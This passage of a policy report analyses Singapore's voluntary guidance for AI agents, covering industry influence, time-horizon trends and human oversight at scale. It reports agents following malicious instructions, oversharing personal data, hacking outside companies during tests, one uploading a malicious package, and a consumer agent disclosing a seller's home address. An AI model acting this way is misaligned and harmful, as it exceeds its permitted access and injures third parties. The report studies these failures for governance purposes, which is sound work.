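Very few companies have published failures through Singapore's programmes. The best example of a published failure comes from Google's test of computer-use agents with three Singapore agencies. Google let IMDA publish a summary, which reports that the agent put unnecessary personal details into applications and sometimes followed malicious instructions, but not how often either happened.

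Developers have disclosed more serious failures elsewhere. According to Chee, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later said their own agents had hacked other organisations. Nothing links those disclosures to Singapore's framework.

### Who shapes whom?

Some companies take part in several stages of Singapore's work on agents. They comment on the guidance, provide examples of it, help design the tests and, in a few cases, sell the testing.

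| Company | Credited in version 1.5? | Part in a case study | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Tested computer-use agents | Consulted on the Agent Testing Kit, premier member of the AI Verify Foundation |
| Microsoft | Yes | Shared its experience of OpenClaw | Consulted on the Agent Testing Kit, premier member of the foundation |
| Amazon | Yes, as Amazon Web Services | None | Consulted on the Agent Testing Kit |
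| Tencent | Yes | Described its coding agent | None found |
| PwC | Yes | Described its report-drafting agents | Accredited tester |
| Knovel | Yes | Tested CDL's system | Accredited tester |
| Resaro and AIDX Tech | Yes | None | Accredited testers |
| Vulcan | No | None | Accredited tester |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | No | None | IMDA cites their published work |

Some of these relationships are several years old. IMDA consulted Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X0PA, among other companies, when it first developed AI Verify. X0PA, a recruitment company, later contributed a case study on agents. Microsoft became a formal partner of IMDA in June 2026. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported that both sides thought AI was moving too fast for any organisation to manage alone.

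A company can shape the framework without commenting on it. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect agents to tools, and IMDA suggests using that connection to filter sensitive data and log what agents do. IMDA also cites Anthropic's research when it warns that a model's written reasoning may not explain its actions. IMDA's reading list includes OpenAI's guide to building agents. Neither company appears in the credits, but that doesn't mean they had no influence or that they refused to help.

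It is harder to find examples of the framework influencing companies than the reverse. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon changed their agents' default settings to match IMDA's advice, the advice would reach far more people than the framework does, but none of the case studies describes such a change.

### The case for drafting with industry

IMDA needs companies because they run the agents and see them fail. For example, MSD found in its case study that a vendor may test an agent thoroughly within its own software but not across the other systems a customer connects. An official who had never managed dozens of software suppliers might easily miss this.

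The need for industry input is greater in a small country, where few officials can have hands-on experience with every kind of agent. According to the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's Lee Wan Sie described exchanges with industry as "critical inputs" to Singapore's AI policy at a foundation event. Companies can also point out advice that wouldn't work, such as a rule that a person must approve every command, which gives little protection once developers start approving commands without reading them.

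Involving companies may also help the framework spread. A bank is more likely to use guidance that its own staff helped improve, and a multinational can introduce it at its offices in other countries. Singapore can't force foreign companies to use the framework or introduce it abroad.

IMDA is fairly open about who took part. It lists contributors, so readers can see, for example, that most of the accredited testers also commented on the framework.

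### The case against

A company that comments on guidance benefits if the guidance recommends what it already does. If enough companies push for such advice, the framework will describe what leading firms do today and recommend nothing they would find difficult. GovTech's case fits this pattern, since its practice came before the published advice.

Version 1.5 has no numerical thresholds and no duty to publish test results or report incidents. Many companies would welcome these omissions, but they may not have asked for them, because IMDA had already chosen a voluntary approach before it invited comments on version 1.0. Readers can't tell whether they did, because the framework lists its contributors without recording what each requested.

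Some members of the AI Verify Foundation say openly that they want influence. In its statement on the foundation's website, BGA, a consultancy that advises companies on government policy, welcomes the foundation as a way for businesses to influence AI rules and tests. There is nothing improper about that, but customers and employees also have an interest in the result, because agents will deal with customers and may take over employees' work. No trade union or consumer association is named among the framework's 62 industry contributors. Consumers had some representation through the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore, which did contribute.

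Testers have a more direct conflict of interest. The AI Verify Foundation tells testing firms that accreditation will let them "shape emerging standards", and it consulted industry on the scope of the assessment before the scheme opened. Established testers know most about what a good test involves, but they could also favour methods they already sell and that a new competitor would struggle to offer.

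On balance, IMDA is right to ask companies how to control an agent, but they are less suited to judge how much risk customers, job applicants and bystanders should accept. IMDA could publish the comments it receives and seek views from people who don't build, sell or test agents, while keeping most of the benefits of working with industry.

### How well do companies keep other voluntary promises?

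Independent researchers have studied voluntary commitments elsewhere more systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its commitments.

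OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. They averaged 17 per cent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company left its models unprotected, because the study could count only what companies disclosed. A company has good reason not to publish every security detail, but it could disclose an outside audit without helping a thief. Without an audit or similar evidence, the public has to take the company's word that its models are protected.

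*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), is closer to Singapore's subject. Its researchers documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers:

| What the index looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 agents had none in public |
| Information about testing by an outsider | 23 of 30 had none |
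| Safety tests specific to agents, among the 13 most autonomous | 4 of 13 disclosed any |

The index describes the market just before Singapore published its framework, so the results don't measure the framework's effect. They also concern the developers of agents, while IMDA mainly addresses deployers. But they suggest that a deployer following IMDA's advice to ask what a vendor's agent can do and how well it works can learn little from public documents.

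Both studies suggest that Singapore shouldn't expect companies to disclose much unless somebody asks them for specific evidence. They also show that outsiders with no legal power can compare companies, provided they define in advance what counts as good evidence.

Scoring companies against the Agentic Framework would be harder. The 16 companies in the White House study had made promises, while no company has to sign Singapore's framework, which mostly lists things to consider. A researcher could still check a few clear points, such as whether a company tells customers they are dealing with an agent and gives them a person to contact. Those answers would show whether the company's practice matched IMDA's advice, but the researcher would also have to find out when and why the company adopted the practice.

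## Can voluntary guidance keep pace with AI agents?

"Keeping pace" can mean that a government revises its guidance quickly, that the guidance fits the agents now in use, or that companies change their practices as fast as the technology changes. Singapore has revised its guidance quickly. The guidance also applies to most of the agent failures of 2026, although IMDA did not write it for many of the organisations where they occurred. There is very little evidence on how fast companies change their practices.

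### How quickly Singapore revises its text

IMDA published version 1.5 of the Agentic Framework 118 days after version 1.0, and the Agent Testing Kit 147 days after that. All three came out in just under nine months.

The best-known measure of AI agents' progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year.

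| Period | Days | Growth in time horizon at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 to version 1.5 | 118 | 2.1 times |
| Version 1.5 to the Agent Testing Kit | 147 | 2.5 times |
| Version 1.0 to the Agent Testing Kit | 265 | 5.3 times |

Agents could therefore complete tasks about five times as long in October as in January. A cruder comparison shows a similar increase. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says the longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, and by November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

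The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same 10 per cent margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, horizons grew by a factor of 4.6 to 6.4 between January and October.

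Agents may be improving more slowly at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This is one commentator's analysis, but it gives good reason to treat the fivefold figure as growth on well-defined tasks, not on everything a company might give an agent.

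### Why task length is not a measure of risk

The ability to do tasks five times as long doesn't make an agent five times as dangerous. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

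An agent's risk depends much more on what it can access than on how long a task it can complete. Sending a payment or deleting a customer's record takes a person only a minute, so an agent with a very short time horizon can do either. An agent that completes a week's worth of market research but has no permission to change anything can at worst produce a bad report. Task length bears directly on only one of the ten factors in IMDA's risk assessment, task complexity.

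Longer tasks can indirectly raise the risk of harm, because they usually involve more actions between human checks. Suppose each action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. The chance of at least one harmful result is then about 2 per cent over 20 actions and nearly 10 per cent over 100. But better models may make fewer mistakes per action, which would lower the risk.

Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer visually than for software tasks. It adds that a horizon of several hours doesn't mean a company can safely delegate tasks of that length, since some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Payments are probably in that category.

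Doubling the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, each doubling represents a more consistent amount of progress, so the growth in 2026 probably reflects real improvement.

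That improvement is uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A retailer's refund agent could therefore become much better at looking up orders without becoming much better at deciding when a customer deserves an exception. IMDA's advice to leave difficult judgments to people still applies, even though agents' technical skills have grown severalfold since January.

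### How long binding rules take to change

The European Union took about eight months to amend the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the amendments' entry into force in July 2026. Its legislators were hurrying to postpone duties that were about to start. IMDA took about half as long between versions of its framework. At METR's rate, time horizons grow nearly fivefold in eight months.

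This comparison slightly favors IMDA. Companies have to comply with an amendment to a law once it takes effect, while IMDA's revision dates show only when it published a new document. The AI Act's broad duties, such as arranging human oversight, also don't need rewriting each time agents improve. The details that go out of date are in the technical standards, which the EU has struggled to finish.

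Singapore's own binding rules aren't especially quick either. The stricter router requirements of June 2026 may take up to 18 months to take effect, even though IMDA didn't need a new statute for them. Much of the delay probably comes from giving companies time to comply, and guidance avoids it only because it is voluntary.

### The incidents of 2026

It is easier to judge from failures than from benchmarks whether the advice fits today's agents. The main failures are the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed from July onwards, starting with OpenAI's at Hugging Face.

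Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from the company's cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

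Tan reported that the Australian health database breach, which prompted questions in Singapore's parliament, was the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Chee described the OpenAI agent involved as experimental.

The consumer cases were smaller. Besides the Australian gym booking, IMDA's Ng Cher Pong cited a Canadian case in which Meta's Muse agent gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address. The agent arranged for a buyer to come to the house without the seller's knowledge.

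| Incident | Who ran the agent | Advice that would have applied | Is the framework meant for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | A developer, in a test | Use a sealed environment, and weigh realistic testing against the damage it could do | Not clearly |
| Anthropic's four cases | A developer, in tests | Restrict network access, and check that forbidden actions fail | Not clearly |
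| Meta's and Google's models | Developers, in tests | The same | Not clearly |
| Australian health database | OpenAI, with an experimental agent | Restrict network access and monitor the agent | Not clearly |
| Muse and the seller's address | Meta, with a consumer product | Protect personal data, and ask before sending it to others | Yes |
| Gym waitlist | Unknown | Ask a person before unusual actions | Only if an organisation deployed the agent |

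Some part of IMDA's advice was relevant in every case, and most of it was already in version 1.0 or in ordinary security practice, so the failures don't show that the text was out of date. Anthropic evidently meant to isolate its tests from the outside world and would have learned nothing new from a document recommending isolation. But IMDA's suggestion, in its advice on OpenClaw, to try forbidden actions before launch might have helped. A tester who first tried to open an outside website from inside the test environment would have discovered the misconfiguration in a few seconds.

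Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender (2026), in an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, argue that the hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right that the companies are responsible, since companies built the models, chose the tests and left the connections open. But Anthropic's account suggests that the models' behaviour mattered too. Even with the same security failures, a model that stopped when it found signs of a real target would have done less damage, so companies are responsible for how their models behave as well as for security.

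### The gap between developers and deployers

The framework arguably applies to OpenAI whenever the company runs an agent in-house, because it also covers agents that a deployer builds itself. But advice on vendor contracts and customer notices is of little use to a laboratory testing an unreleased model. The laboratory needs to know how to contain a system whose abilities nobody has measured yet, and the framework offers much less guidance on that.

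Other voluntary frameworks have a similar emphasis. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares public frameworks by where they place final authority over an agent's actions. It rates the Singapore and NIST frameworks "strongly downstream", meaning that authority rests mainly with the organisation that uses the AI. It rates Japan's framework as downstream and the EU's as mixed, leaning towards the developer.

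Wang thinks deployers should have the final say on individual business actions because they know the context and bear the consequences. A model developer can't know whether a hospital has a contract with a particular supplier or a bank may send a file to a particular country. Wang accepts strong controls on developers where the danger comes from the model's capabilities. He also uses the comparison to promote his own system for recording and approving agents' actions, which gives deployers a central role.

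The case for deployers' authority is persuasive for payments and personnel files. It is weaker for the 2026 incidents, because the affected organisations, such as Hugging Face, had neither developed nor deployed the agents. Giving authority to whoever runs an agent doesn't protect a third party whose system the agent breaks into.

Writing guidance for deployers makes sense for a small jurisdiction. Singapore's regulators have authority over the country's banks and retailers, which can limit an agent's permissions whichever model it uses. But these deployers can't retrain a model that ignores signs that it has gone too far, or easily find out how often it does so. They depend on the developer for both, and most developers publish little about how they test their agents. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tests models, which may eventually give deployers some independent evidence.

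The framework also does not address individuals. If the gym customer had set up a personal agent at home, IMDA's advice would have reached them only through the software's supplier. Hong Kong's guidance does include some recommendations for individuals.

### When people can't watch everything

IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". For example, if a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each action takes one minute to review, the company needs about 167 hours of review every day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the agents refer only 1 per cent of their actions to a reviewer, one person can check them in 100 minutes.

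That leaves 9,900 actions a day that nobody checks beforehand, so the company depends on its system limits and on choosing the right 1 per cent to refer. It can raise an alert for every payment above $500 quite reliably, but it can't write an alert for a harmful action that nobody has thought of. If the number of actions grows fivefold while the number of reviewers stays the same, the company has to refer only 0.2 per cent of actions or let reviewers spend less time on each.

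### The Accountability Horizon theorem

A recent mathematical result seems to set a harder limit. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that once AI agents are autonomous enough, nobody can fairly divide responsibility for certain outcomes among the individuals involved. It names Singapore's framework as one that assumes accountability is achievable but has no formal test of when it is.

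Their theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent, each influencing the other. For example, an agent may recommend a treatment, a doctor may respond, and the agent may then adjust its next recommendation. The theorem asks whether an allocation of responsibility can meet four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only participants whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility |
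| Foreseeability | A participant's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant has a share above some minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 100 per cent |

The mathematics also depends on three assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a mixture of doing what people would want and acting on private information. Participants must be able to foresee an outcome to some extent if and only if they can affect it. The feedback loop must also settle into a stable state.

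Tibebu and Shemtaga then multiply two measures of an agent's autonomy: how often it acts outside human approval, and how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Both run from 0 to 1. Let *a* be the lowest product for any AI agent in such a loop, and let *n* be the number of participants, human and artificial, in the smallest loop. The argument has four steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop, so only they can bear responsibility for them.
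2. Each participant can foresee such an outcome with a probability of at most 1 − *a*, because part of what the agents do is unpredictable to everyone else.
3. The shares of responsibility therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. If that total is less than 1, some responsibility is left over. This happens whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold for a loop of *n* participants, 1 − 1/*n*, is the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for two participants, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. In a loop of three where *a* is 0.7, each participant can bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility, which leaves 10 per cent that nobody can bear.

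In this model, adding audits helps only if they also make the agents more predictable or less independent. One-way review, in which officials check an AI system's drafts and the system doesn't adapt to their responses during the same decision, avoids the problem completely because it creates no feedback loop. This is true however autonomous the agent is.

### What the theorem shows about real deployments

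None of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three main examples crosses the threshold. Their medical system scores 0.175 and their trading system 0.621, both below the threshold of about 0.67, and their government system has no loop. They had to raise the trading agents' autonomy to produce a case that fails. They also ran 3,000 randomly generated systems through the model, which confirmed that their calculations follow the theory, but they say this doesn't test whether the theory describes real deployments.

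Recruiters' corrections can change how X0PA's hiring agent ranks candidates later, so the agent and a recruiter form a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5. If the two measures of autonomy were equal, each would have to exceed about 0.71 for the theorem to apply. The agent is probably well below 0.71, because recruiters make the final decisions and it acts without human approval fairly rarely.

The foreseeability condition is a more serious weakness. Suppose a worker alone in an empty warehouse leaves a heater on, which carries a 1 per cent risk of fire, and the warehouse burns down. Under this condition, the worker can bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility, while completeness requires somebody to bear all of it. The conditions conflict even though there is no AI and no loop. Courts instead ask whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm, not whether the harm was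 likely.

This also undermines the claim that a fair allocation always exists below the threshold. The theorem limits how much each participant can foresee, but it doesn't guarantee that the amounts add up to 100 per cent. Tibebu and Shemtaga fill that gap with a legal test of causation, which is in effect another assumption. A score below the threshold therefore wouldn't, on its own, assure a company that a fair allocation exists.

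A larger loop can also tolerate more autonomy, since more participants can share the blame. This is odd, because in most organisations spreading responsibility across ten parties makes it harder to hold anybody to account.

The theorem is still a useful warning against naming an "accountable" employee who can neither predict nor influence what an agent does. But it applies only to dividing responsibility among individuals, and Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can be collective. The law already allows something similar under joint and several liability, where an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of several defendants, who then settle the shares among themselves. IMDA holds the deployer accountable as an organisation, and Singapore could give that principle legal force without working out what percentage of a mistake each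 engineer could have foreseen.

### How fast does practice change?

Nobody has measured how quickly companies change the way they run agents, and IMDA's case studies don't include a time period to compare with the 118 days between versions.

GovTech, a technology agency, took six months to add a third coding agent to its first two. MAS is giving financial firms two years to meet its expectations on controls. If METR's rate continued for those two years, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold. METR warns that speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught", so this figure is a rough illustration of the mismatch, not a forecast.

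Frequent revisions to guidance can even slow companies down. A firm that started adopting version 1.0 on the day it appeared and needed nine months would have finished in late October. By then IMDA had published version 1.5, edited it and released a testing kit. The firm's managers might reasonably decide to wait for a stable version before starting again. IMDA could reduce this problem by marking which advice it expects to keep, such as limiting permissions, and which it expects to replace, such as how to verify an agent's identity.

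### Does faster guidance make agents safer?

The response to OpenClaw shows how quickly soft law can work. Within about six months of its release, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner and IMDA had both published warnings or advice about it. A legislature would be unlikely to pass a statute on one kind of personal assistant that quickly, or to want to. IMDA could also be specific, because a mistake in its advice would be easy to correct. Legislators who expect a text to last ten years have to write in more general terms.

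Six months is still a long time for people who had already installed one of its malicious add-ons. The parts of the framework that change fastest also aren't necessarily the ones that prevent the most harm. The 2026 incidents mostly involved network access, permissions and personal data, and sound advice on these has been available for years. Quick revision helps most with new problems, such as attackers planting instructions in an agent's memory or agents impersonating each other.

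Critics of soft law can point out that the developers whose agents broke into other systems were among the best-informed organisations in the world. They employ safety researchers, and IMDA draws on some of their work. If even these companies failed to isolate a test, publishing more guidance seems unlikely to help. As agents become more capable, companies also lose more business by delaying, while there is still no penalty for ignoring IMDA's advice. Because much of the harm falls on outsiders, even a well-run company may spend too little on prevention.

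But existing law didn't prevent the break-ins either, although unauthorised access to computers is already a crime in many countries. Fines work by giving companies a reason to check their networks for misconfigurations beforehand, and somebody still has to work out which checks are worth requiring. Published guidance and the developers' own incident reports can help with that. Severe penalties might also make companies less willing to disclose what went wrong, unless the law required them to report it.

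This reply shows that penalties need good guidance, but it doesn't show that guidance alone is enough. Confirming that a test environment is sealed costs very little compared with training a model, and a rule requiring this check would rarely need updating. Singapore could adopt such a rule for tests on its own territory, but it couldn't enforce one on a laboratory in California, where the rule would have to come from American law or from the developers.
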